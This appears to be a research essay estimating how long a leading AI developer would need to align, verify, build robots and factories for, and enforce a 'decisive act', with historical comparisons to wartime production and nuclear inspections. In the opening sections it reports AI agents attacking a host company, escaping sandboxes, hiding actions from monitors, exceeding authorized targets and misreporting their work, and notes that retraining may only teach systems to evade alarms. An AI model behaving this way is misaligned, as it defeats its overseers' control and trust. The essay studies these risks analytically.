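The chance of passing may rise as the team learns. But it may also rise because the team retrained its system until an alarm stopped, which may only have taught the system not to set off that alarm. Soares warns that removing symptoms is usually much easier than fixing the cause, and that the detectors will eventually stop raising alarms even though the system isn't safe to run. Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden from their agents for a similar reason. A developer would need a supply of hidden tests, because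 passing a test means little once the system has been trained against it.

### How long the delays of 2026 lasted

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026 for safety reasons, which gives some idea of how long a leading developer takes to recover from a failed check. The first interruption came in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

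On August 18 OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work on its next model, Astra, was waiting for more secure infrastructure. The company moved safety and alignment work to that infrastructure first. It restarted the large run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Even after the restart, the new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

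In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found.

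OpenAI resumed training before outsiders had verified all its security fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on October 22 two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed several more vulnerabilities from an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A developer preparing a decisive act would have to wait for that verification, so its pauses would be longer than OpenAI's.

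The longest delay was over a model's behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of its authorization or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had recently reported a test of similar behaviour in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Good results for one version evidently don't guarantee good results for the next, so a developer has to verify the exact version it intends to use.

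OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the new model's safety tests, is dated November 17, which implies a delay of seven or eight weeks. This is the closest we have to a measurement of the delay caused by failing a behavioural check, but it is imperfect. OpenAI may already have been working on GPT-6.2 when it gave up on GPT-6.1, in which case the repair took longer than the delay. OpenAI was also deciding whether to sell a product that it could correct or withdraw later, and a decisive act would require much stronger evidence.

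### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are illustrations, not forecasts. They count the months of aligning and verifying that remain when the leader crosses the threshold.

| Case | Aligning | First verification | Failed tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 month | 1 month | none | 2 months |
| Middle | 3 months | 2 months | one, costing 3 months | 8 months |
| High | 12 months | 2 months | two, costing 5 months each | 24 months |

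The low case assumes that researchers already know how to measure every failure that matters. It also assumes that the developer has its tests, secure computing clusters and outside evaluators ready beforehand, and that automated researchers do most of the alignment work. The month for alignment is about twelve times as long as Sonnet 5's 60-hour run, which leaves room for a larger system and longer experiments. The month for verification allows several week-long trials but not a second attempt. The total of two months is below Yudkowsky's minimum for any project that would take a reckless developer more than four months, so this case also assumes either that he was too pessimistic or that the developer did much of the extra work before the threshold.

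The middle case assumes some problems that nobody had a test for, so people have to work out what to measure before the agents can help. It also assumes that the system fails verification once, which is the average number of failures if each attempt has a 50% chance of passing. Repairing the system takes a month and repeating the tests takes two, which is somewhat longer than the delay between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 because the standard of proof is higher. The total matches Yudkowsky's minimum for a 16-month project.

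In the high case, the team makes a discovery of the kind Soares listed and has to redesign and retrain the system, which takes a year. The new version fails verification twice, and each repair takes three months because the faults are deeper. The total is two years, which is Yudkowsky's upper limit for the minimum time needed, so a project could well take longer.

The middle estimate is the most reasonable one to plan with, though the risks around it are uneven, since the low estimate is six months shorter and the high estimate is 16 months longer. All three also assume that all of Soares's long chunks are finished by the threshold.

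## Time to build factories, robots and other physical means

A developer whose system has passed verification still needs the physical means for the system to act. These might be computers the developer already owns, or a million robots from factories that don't exist yet. The build stage can take from a few weeks to several years, depending on the act.

### Which acts need new machines

An act that works through existing institutions needs little new equipment. For example, if the AI helps governments agree on a ban on dangerous AI and then helps inspectors enforce it, the developer needs computers to run the system, and the inspectors need cameras, sensors and secure record-keeping systems. Factories already make these things in huge numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world makes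 about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion miniature sensors a year. Ten million cameras for inspectors would be about 0.14% of annual camera production.

Other acts need a lot of computing power, perhaps because thousands of copies of the AI have to work at once. The leader probably already owns most of what it needs, because training the AI required large data centres. If it doesn't, it has to rent or build more.

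The slowest acts depend on having far more machines than anyone else. The leader might want enough robots to guard and inspect every large computing site, or an industrial base so big that rivals stop competing. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a leader that plans to win through this fourfold advantage must already be two years ahead.

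An act might even require a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, such as one that assembles products atom by atom. A developer could hardly schedule the work of inventing and building it, because there is no record of similar projects on which to base an estimate.

Acts that need little hardware usually need more cooperation from other people. Choosing one may only move the delay to a later stage.

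### Robot production in 2025

Robots are a useful test case because they are hard to make and an act that needs physical work would probably need a lot of them. These are Denain and Rivière's estimates of world output:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
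| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is less impressive than it looks, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing. Growth in quadrupeds is a better guide, because companies buy them for inspection and security work.

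Manufacturers' plans are a poor guide to how many robots they will build. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics' Oregon factory can build over 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500.

They then ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no constraint. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. A leader with a very capable AI might expand production faster, but their figures are for the whole world's industry, and a single developer could command only part of it.

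### Factories and gearboxes

Output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is no object. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and in most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Besides the construction work, engineers have to install and test precision equipment and get the process to work.

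An American developer would save time by refitting an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months, instead of building a new one. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. Refitting saves little time in China, where building a new plant is just as fast.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this on Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet, but cut the number of robots by 40 per cent because they think the target is slightly overstated. The resulting production density is close to that of car factories. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, who could train during construction. These are not large numbers for a big country, so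 labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Gearboxes are a bigger problem. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, to trade speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which robots use in weight-bearing joints, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per humanoid, the supply of each type is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid.

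If reducers became plentiful, torque sensors and precision encoders would cap output at about 1.25 million humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands would reach the limits sooner, because they could need three times as many reducers.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, though, because their tolerances are in micrometres and their factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. After a surge in demand, output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

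80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* gets much higher numbers from a simpler method, which compares robots with cars by weight. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If car factories could make half that weight in robots, at 80 kg each, they would produce more than 800 million robots a year. But that many humanoids would need about 5 billion planetary reducers, about 1,700 times what the world makes now. Robots have far more motors and joints per kilogram than cars do, so weight is a bad measure of how hard they are to build.

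### What wartime production achieved

Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast output grew when governments urgently wanted something. A multiplier of 2.8 in the table means factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
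| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases most like robotics, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber is well above that range and drones are a little below it. If the increase were the same for robots, output of quadrupeds would double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

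Synthetic rubber had the highest multiplier, 4.65 times a year, but the United States started from almost nothing and still needed four years to build the industry, even with enormous government funding during a war. At that rate, output grows more than 460-fold in four years, which may be only just enough if the first year's output is tiny. A decisive act that needs a new kind of machine would also start from almost nothing.

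Drone makers in Ukraine started in workshops without proper production lines and reached an output of more than 2 million drones a year. Machines that people can assemble on a bench from parts already on the market avoid the delay of building a factory, which is a good reason to choose an act that uses them.

### Three years after a surge in demand

Putting the factory and component limits together, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly production rates at the end of 2030:

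| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoids and quadrupeds get closer to two years of growth than three, because much of 2028 goes into building factories. The wartime multipliers alone would have given 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures are more credible because they account for a scarce component.

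Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, expects this to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organization METR, he allowed 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots worked well six years before the debate but still weren't everywhere. He attributes this to thin profits and the difficulty of making the robots reliable, not to the lack of a big technical breakthrough. Cotra thinks that poor software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies, so better AI would quickly make existing robots useful.

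A decisive act needs less than Lee has in mind, because its robots don't have to be profitable or durable. Lee himself says that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. His objection is much stronger for an act that needs millions of robots.

### Three stages of industrial growth

AI could also run the expansion itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the resulting growth into three stages:

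1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice as they work.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines build almost anything, and copy themselves in days or weeks.

The first stage could start soonest because it needs no new robots. Forethought estimates that it would raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning would make firms about three times as productive, because the top firms are already that much more productive than the average. Twice as many people would do manual work, because AI would have taken over the office jobs. These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

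The estimate is generous for a developer in a hurry. The best firms may be ahead partly because they hire the best workers, so the calculation may count some of the same gain twice. The last factor depends on millions of people changing jobs, and one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought many of them would rather live on benefits. Without that factor, the gain is at most sixfold. Workers also need materials and machines, which AI advice can't supply immediately. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts the tenfold gain within a few years, so a developer with a lead of months would get only part of it.

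For the second stage, Forethought estimates that self-replicating factories would double in number about once a year. "Self-replicating" means that the whole network of mines, power plants, parts makers and assembly lines can produce another network like it without human labour, even if no single robot can copy itself.

To reach the figure, Forethought first finds that American manufacturing's yearly output is worth a little under half as much as its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double, or about 17 months if each new factory started work at once. Forethought then assumes that AI management would make this two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

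The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that works day and night and matches a very good worker might produce $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But somebody also has to build the factories, and doing that in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate to about one year because AI would replace expensive office staff. These large adjustments in both directions make the estimate imprecise. In its appendix, Forethought even concludes at one point that the doubling time is probably a few years.

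### The input-output calculation

Binder's estimate uses better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These tables, combined with records of the equipment each industry owns, make it possible to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it made to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, explains this calculation in detail.

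For each industry, the calculation needs three quantities per dollar of yearly output: the materials and services it uses up, the buildings and machines it must own, and how much of that equipment wears out each year. Robots and computers take the place of workers. The next step is to find the mix of industries in which everything can grow at the same rate, with each industry making just enough to supply the others, replace worn-out equipment and add new capacity. The fastest such rate is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The time to double is:

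- doubling time = 0.69 / yearly growth rate

With robots at $30,000 each and plants keeping their present hours, the growth rate is 0.56 and the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If the plants run around the clock, it doubles in about 11 months, but allowing for construction delays, costlier mining and a replacement for fossil fuels brings the doubling time back to 1.2 years. At present hours, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time in the series from 1.2 years to 2.1, although Binder writes that such an increase would make no significant difference. The longer doubling time would matter a great deal to anyone trying to finish before their lead ran out.

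Construction delays also limit how much a better AI can help. If machines produce new machines at a yearly rate *r*, but each takes *d* years to start work, the growth rate *g* satisfies:

- *g* = *r* × e^(−*gd*)

With *r* = 0.8 and no delay, capacity doubles in about 10 months. A six-month delay lengthens that to 14 months. If the AI then doubled *r* to 1.6, the doubling time would fall to about five months without the delay, but only to eight and a half with it. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, without any new technology, cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, better management and older production methods that use more labour could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

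These rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output today but would be 17 per cent of the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's mix to that one while people's living standards stay the same. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity and other utilities take about four years to double at present operating hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock and new plants start work immediately. With realistic construction delays, doubling takes about four years even if everything runs around the clock.

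A decisive act doesn't require the whole economy to double. A leader that needs robots can divert steel, parts and power from other users if it has priority access to them. In the same model, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four, roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates. But the model assumes full automation from the start, which a developer that has just crossed the threshold won't have.

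### Counting the doublings

Suppose an act needs factories that can make 800,000 robots a year, and the first one opens nine months after the developer decides to build it, with a capacity of 100,000 a year. Reaching eight times that capacity takes three doublings. In general:

- number of doublings = log₂(capacity needed / capacity of the first factory)
- total time = time to open the first factory + number of doublings × doubling time

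If capacity doubles every 12 months, the developer is ready after 9 + 3 × 12 = 45 months, or after 27 months if it doubles every six. Growth might also speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after capacity had doubled twice, the third doubling would take six months instead of 12, and the total would fall from 45 months to 39.

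The developer may need a certain number of robots rather than a rate of production. If capacity grows smoothly from 100,000 robots a year to 800,000 over the three years, the factories make about a million robots in that time. A developer that needed only 100,000 would have them less than a year after the first factory opened, before capacity had doubled once.

The developer could also build eight factories at the same time and have the full capacity at month nine. This is much faster than waiting for robots to build the other seven, and a rich developer with government support would try it. But making 800,000 humanoids a year takes 4.8 million planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Self-replication therefore matters mainly when the act needs more than existing industry can supply. For anything smaller, the important factor is how much of that industry the developer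 can buy or requisition.

### Would a superintelligence keep learning faster?

Manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. In the industries Forethought looked at, costs usually halve after production has doubled one to ten times, and for the economy as a whole after about three doublings. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that these figures come from human engineers, and that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings because it would learn more from each unit.

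The opposing view is that the gain would come only once. If a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot as people do, then it learns as much from making 10 billion robots as people would from making 100 billion. Its costs drop early, but each later halving takes as many doublings of cumulative production as before. For the curve to stay steeper permanently, the superintelligence's advantage per robot would have to keep growing, from ten times to a thousand and beyond, and it isn't obvious why it would.

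One reason the ratio between a superintelligence and human engineers might grow without limit is that people get stuck. A company run by ten-year-olds might never make a working robot, however many it tried to build. Trained engineers can put up a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while people without their knowledge of physics needed a long series of failures. On this view, human engineers would eventually stop improving and a superintelligence would carry on. But both could still follow the same curve until the humans stop improving.

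An example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that under human direction the cost of a robot halves every three doublings. If the AI makes a one-time gain, it learns ten times as much from each robot, but the slope of the curve stays the same. If the AI keeps learning faster, there is no initial jump, but the cost halves every one and a half doublings. The table gives the cost of a robot as a share of today's cost.

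| Doublings of total production | Human direction | One-time gain | Lasting faster learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 23% | 25% |
| 9 | 13% | 6% | 2% |

For the first three doublings, the one-time gain is better. The two views differ greatly only after that, which would take several years if each doubling takes about a year. For a developer with a lead of a year or two, the size of the initial gain therefore matters much more than the slope of the curve.

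Some people expect that gain to be very large. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one reader guessed that people could reach a billion humanoids a year in about five years with a mobilization like that of the Second World War, and that superintelligence could do it in about one, though he called these wild guesses. Going from 16,000 a year to a billion takes about 16 doublings, so doing it in one year would require capacity to double about every three weeks. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, so nearly all the growth would have to come from converting existing factories at once, with hardly any mistakes, and the makers of reducers and other parts would have to grow just as fast.

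New technology could conceivably allow much faster growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a solar power system designed to be light and to last only a year could reproduce itself in weeks. Complex products such as chips may take longer. The design also uses solar cells and other components that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so the developer would have to build that industry before it could grow this fast.

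### Data centres and their power supply

Large data centres are the best recent evidence of how fast AI developers can build, since the developers have plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

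xAI's first Colossus went up much faster. An investor report by BOND, citing the company, says that it took 122 days from the start of work on site, after others had told xAI to expect 24 months. The company used a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it already had a building. As with car plants, starting from an existing building is what makes a time of months possible. The 122 days also leave out whatever planning and purchasing came before work on the site.

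The developer first has to get the equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about half a year for buying a large number of AI chips, one to two years for building a data centre costing around $3 billion, and two to three years for building a very large data centre or a power plant. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes two years, so an act that needs more chips than the world already makes would be slow even before work on the data centre starts.

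Getting electricity to a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. A typical American solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid studies, and a transmission line takes about ten, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers often use gas turbines instead, partly because gas plants can be built fairly quickly. But buyers who order a turbine now may not receive it until the early 2030s.

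Much of the time needed to build factories and other physical means is spent waiting. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers reflect how many customers are ahead in the queue more than how long one takes to make. A government could shorten the wait by moving a developer to the front of the queue or waiving a permit. A private company acting alone would have to buy out other customers, which might lead rivals to ask why. Rivals could probably also spot the site in satellite images, because large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible from above.

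### Low, middle and high estimates

These durations are illustrations, like those for aligning and verifying. They assume that the developer starts building when it crosses the threshold.

| Case | What the developer builds | Preparing the site or factory | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | one site in an existing building, with equipment already on the market | 4 months | none | 4 months |
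| Middle | tens of thousands of machines from a refitted factory | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| High | a new industry that has to double three times | 12 months | 36 months | 48 months |

The low case assumes that building takes as long as it did for the first Colossus, and that the developer can get chips, power and other equipment without queueing. If the act needs only what the developer already owns, the build stage takes no time.

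In the middle case, the developer spends nine months refitting a car plant, which is near the slow end of the range for American plants, and then nine months on production. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 machines a year could make at most 75,000 in that time, and fewer if it starts slowly. If AI direction made the plant six times as productive, as in Forethought's estimate without the extra workers, production would take six weeks. The total would still be ten and a half months unless the AI also sped up the refit.

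The high case is four years, with one year for the first factory and then three doublings that take a year each. That is the same as for synthetic rubber, and about as long as it takes to double electricity supply. The developer could shorten this by building several factories at once, if it can get the parts. The work could also take longer, since a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries.

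## Time to carry out the act and begin enforcement

A developer with a verified system and the right equipment still has to carry out the act and start enforcing the result. This could take a few weeks or several years, depending mostly on how many places the act has to reach and whether the people in charge of them cooperate.

### One event or many sites

An act that works from one place can be over in days. For example, if the governments that host every leading developer have already agreed to halt large training runs, they can all give the order on the same day. A campaign has to reach many places separately, so if inspectors have to visit every large computing site in the world, it isn't over until they have dealt with the last one.

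Suppose there are 600 sites and 50 teams of inspectors, and each visit takes a week including travel. The teams finish in 12 weeks, and 100 teams would finish in six. But if the owners of ten sites keep the inspectors out for eight months, the campaign takes at least eight months, however many teams there are. The average site still takes only 11 days. With enough teams:

- duration of the campaign = the longest time that any one site takes to find, enter and deal with

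The only sites that matter are those that could help a rival reach the threshold. If that takes 100,000 chips, inspectors can leave a room with 50 chips until later. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a rival might link smaller sites, with groups of about 5,000 chips carrying out a large training run together. The inspectors may therefore have to cover far more than the giant data centres.

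### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a long lead in a technology it wanted to keep from a rival. It tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. But for most of that time, the United States had very few bombs.

| Year | Bombs built (official) | Stockpile (official) | Stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
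| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, and the higher series comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The official count is probably better, since the government knew how many bombs it had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the government didn't release its figures for these years until 1993. In both series, the United States built most of its bombs in the last two years of the monopoly.

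Even those numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In the early years, a crew of about 40 needed two days to assemble each bomb, and only about 30 aircraft could carry one. If a plan had required 50 bombs, the country would have had to wait until about three years after its first test, leaving roughly a year of its lead. For 150 bombs, it would have had to wait until about the time of the Soviet test, or later.

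Hardly anyone who debated the matter knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law on atomic energy, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

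The American government first sought an agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country, and punish violators without any Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. By the time it abstained in the December vote on the plan, more than 17 months of the American lead had passed and no inspections had begun.

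Some prominent people wanted to use force, or at least threaten it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war while it alone had the bomb, to make the Soviet Union accept international control. John von Neumann favoured attacking early, because he expected a war in any case and thought waiting would make it worse. Opponents thought an unprovoked attack would be monstrous and that the Soviet army could respond by occupying western Europe. The attack might also have failed. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities, as the war plan required, would not by itself make the country surrender. Even after a surrender, somebody would have had to keep a vast and hostile country from restarting its bomb programme.

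The government also misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the earliest the Soviet Union might have a bomb was mid-1950, and the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. If American leaders had timed a plan to finish in 1952, they would have thought they had a year to spare.

The first Soviet bomb was not a usable force either. CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a table posted by an Indian disarmament group, gives unofficial estimates of one Soviet bomb in 1949 and five in 1950, when the United States had about 300. The leader in AI couldn't count on such a margin, because a rival's unaligned system might be dangerous as soon as it runs. But a developer can copy a model in hours, while every new bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, so the American delay is a better guide to acts that need machines or trained people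 than to acts that need only software.

### How quickly inspectors have started work

Since then, inspectors have started work much faster than Baruch's talks would suggest.

| Case | Agreement | First inspections | Main work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | July 1988 (7 months) | May 1991 (3 years 5 months) |
| Iraq's chemical weapons | April 1991 | May to June 1991 (about 2 months) | mid-1994 (about 3 years) |
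| Syria's declared chemical weapons | September 2013 | October 2013 (within 2 weeks) | June 2014 (9 months) |

The missile treaty took longest to start because both countries had to ratify it. The Security Council imposed terms on Iraq, which had just lost a war, but the United Nations had to set up a new commission to carry out most of the inspections. Syria faced the threat of American air strikes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already had trained inspectors. Its first team reached Damascus four days after the Security Council's decision.

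Syria also shows how one site can hold up a campaign. By the end of October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, but fighting kept them out of the other two. By late April 2014, about 92 per cent of the declared chemicals had left the country or been destroyed. Nearly all the rest was at one site near Damascus, which added about two months because convoys couldn't reach it until June. Destroying the last of the exported chemicals took until January 2016.

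Enforcement remained incomplete after the declared work was finished. Iraq hid its offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, four years after inspections began. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and in 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. United Nations investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Similarly, a rival might need only one hidden computing site to defeat a decisive act.

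AI inspectors would also have to be on site much more often than nuclear inspectors usually are. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or about one every five months at the average facility. A developer could finish a large training run in that time, so the inspectors would need to keep people or cameras in the data centres.

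### Setting up AI monitoring

The quickest way to monitor AI is to send inspectors. They could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work, but they would still need permission to enter.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives each country 120 days to find and register its chip clusters and gather them into monitored sites. The rule covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the size the treaty bans.

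They expect that authorities could find large data centres in days or weeks. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They suggest that countries declare every site with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, and every site with more than 10,000 in the next 30. On that schedule, the sites most useful to a rival would be under monitoring after 40 days. Moving smaller clusters to monitored sites could take longer, because those sites may not have room for them.

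The 120 days begin only when the treaty enters into force. As Scher and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I nuclear arms treaty in 1991, but it didn't enter into force until 1994. A similar ratification delay would use up more of the lead than all the inspections.

Other researchers expect AI monitoring to take years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need relatively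 little preparation. But they expect cheats to get round monitoring devices and security features in chips until engineers have made substantial progress on both.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. An inspector can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, but would find it much harder to confirm that a running one is doing only permitted work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. So enforcement could start with a shutdown, and authorities could reopen sites as better monitoring became available. The years spent developing that monitoring would then come after enforcement began, so they would not add to the required lead. But a shutdown would hurt everyone who depends on AI, and governments would face growing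 pressure to lift it.

Better monitoring is still at an early stage. The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the technology. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot system in mid-2026, which covers one rack of Nvidia chips, while a large data centre has thousands.

The time needed varies considerably between devices. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya studied devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Taps on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre and could be installed in existing buildings. Taps on the copper cables inside would need at least a year of work before they could be manufactured. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant device for existing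 chips in under two years, and then start fitting it. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that security features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting these features to existing chips might take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips.

A leader that wanted such devices ready at the enforcement start would therefore have to begin work on them well before the threshold.

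### How long enforcement has to last

A two-year ban needs no more lead than a 50-year ban, but a ban that ends too early may achieve nothing.

Suppose a rival would reach the threshold 12 months after the leader, and enforcement starts in month nine, when the rival is three months short. If enforcement collapses two years later and the rival has kept its researchers and chips, it reaches the threshold in month 36 instead of month 12. That two-year delay is enough if the leader needed 18 months to build something that makes the world permanently safer, but not if it needed ten years. The rival could arrive sooner if chips and methods have improved in the meantime.

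Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, less than eight years after inspections began, and didn't return until 2002. Scher and colleagues expect that an AI halt covering only the United States and China would fail in a couple of years, when another country caught up. So a leader could start enforcement in time and still have to extend it to the rest of the world before others caught up.

### Pressure inside the winning project

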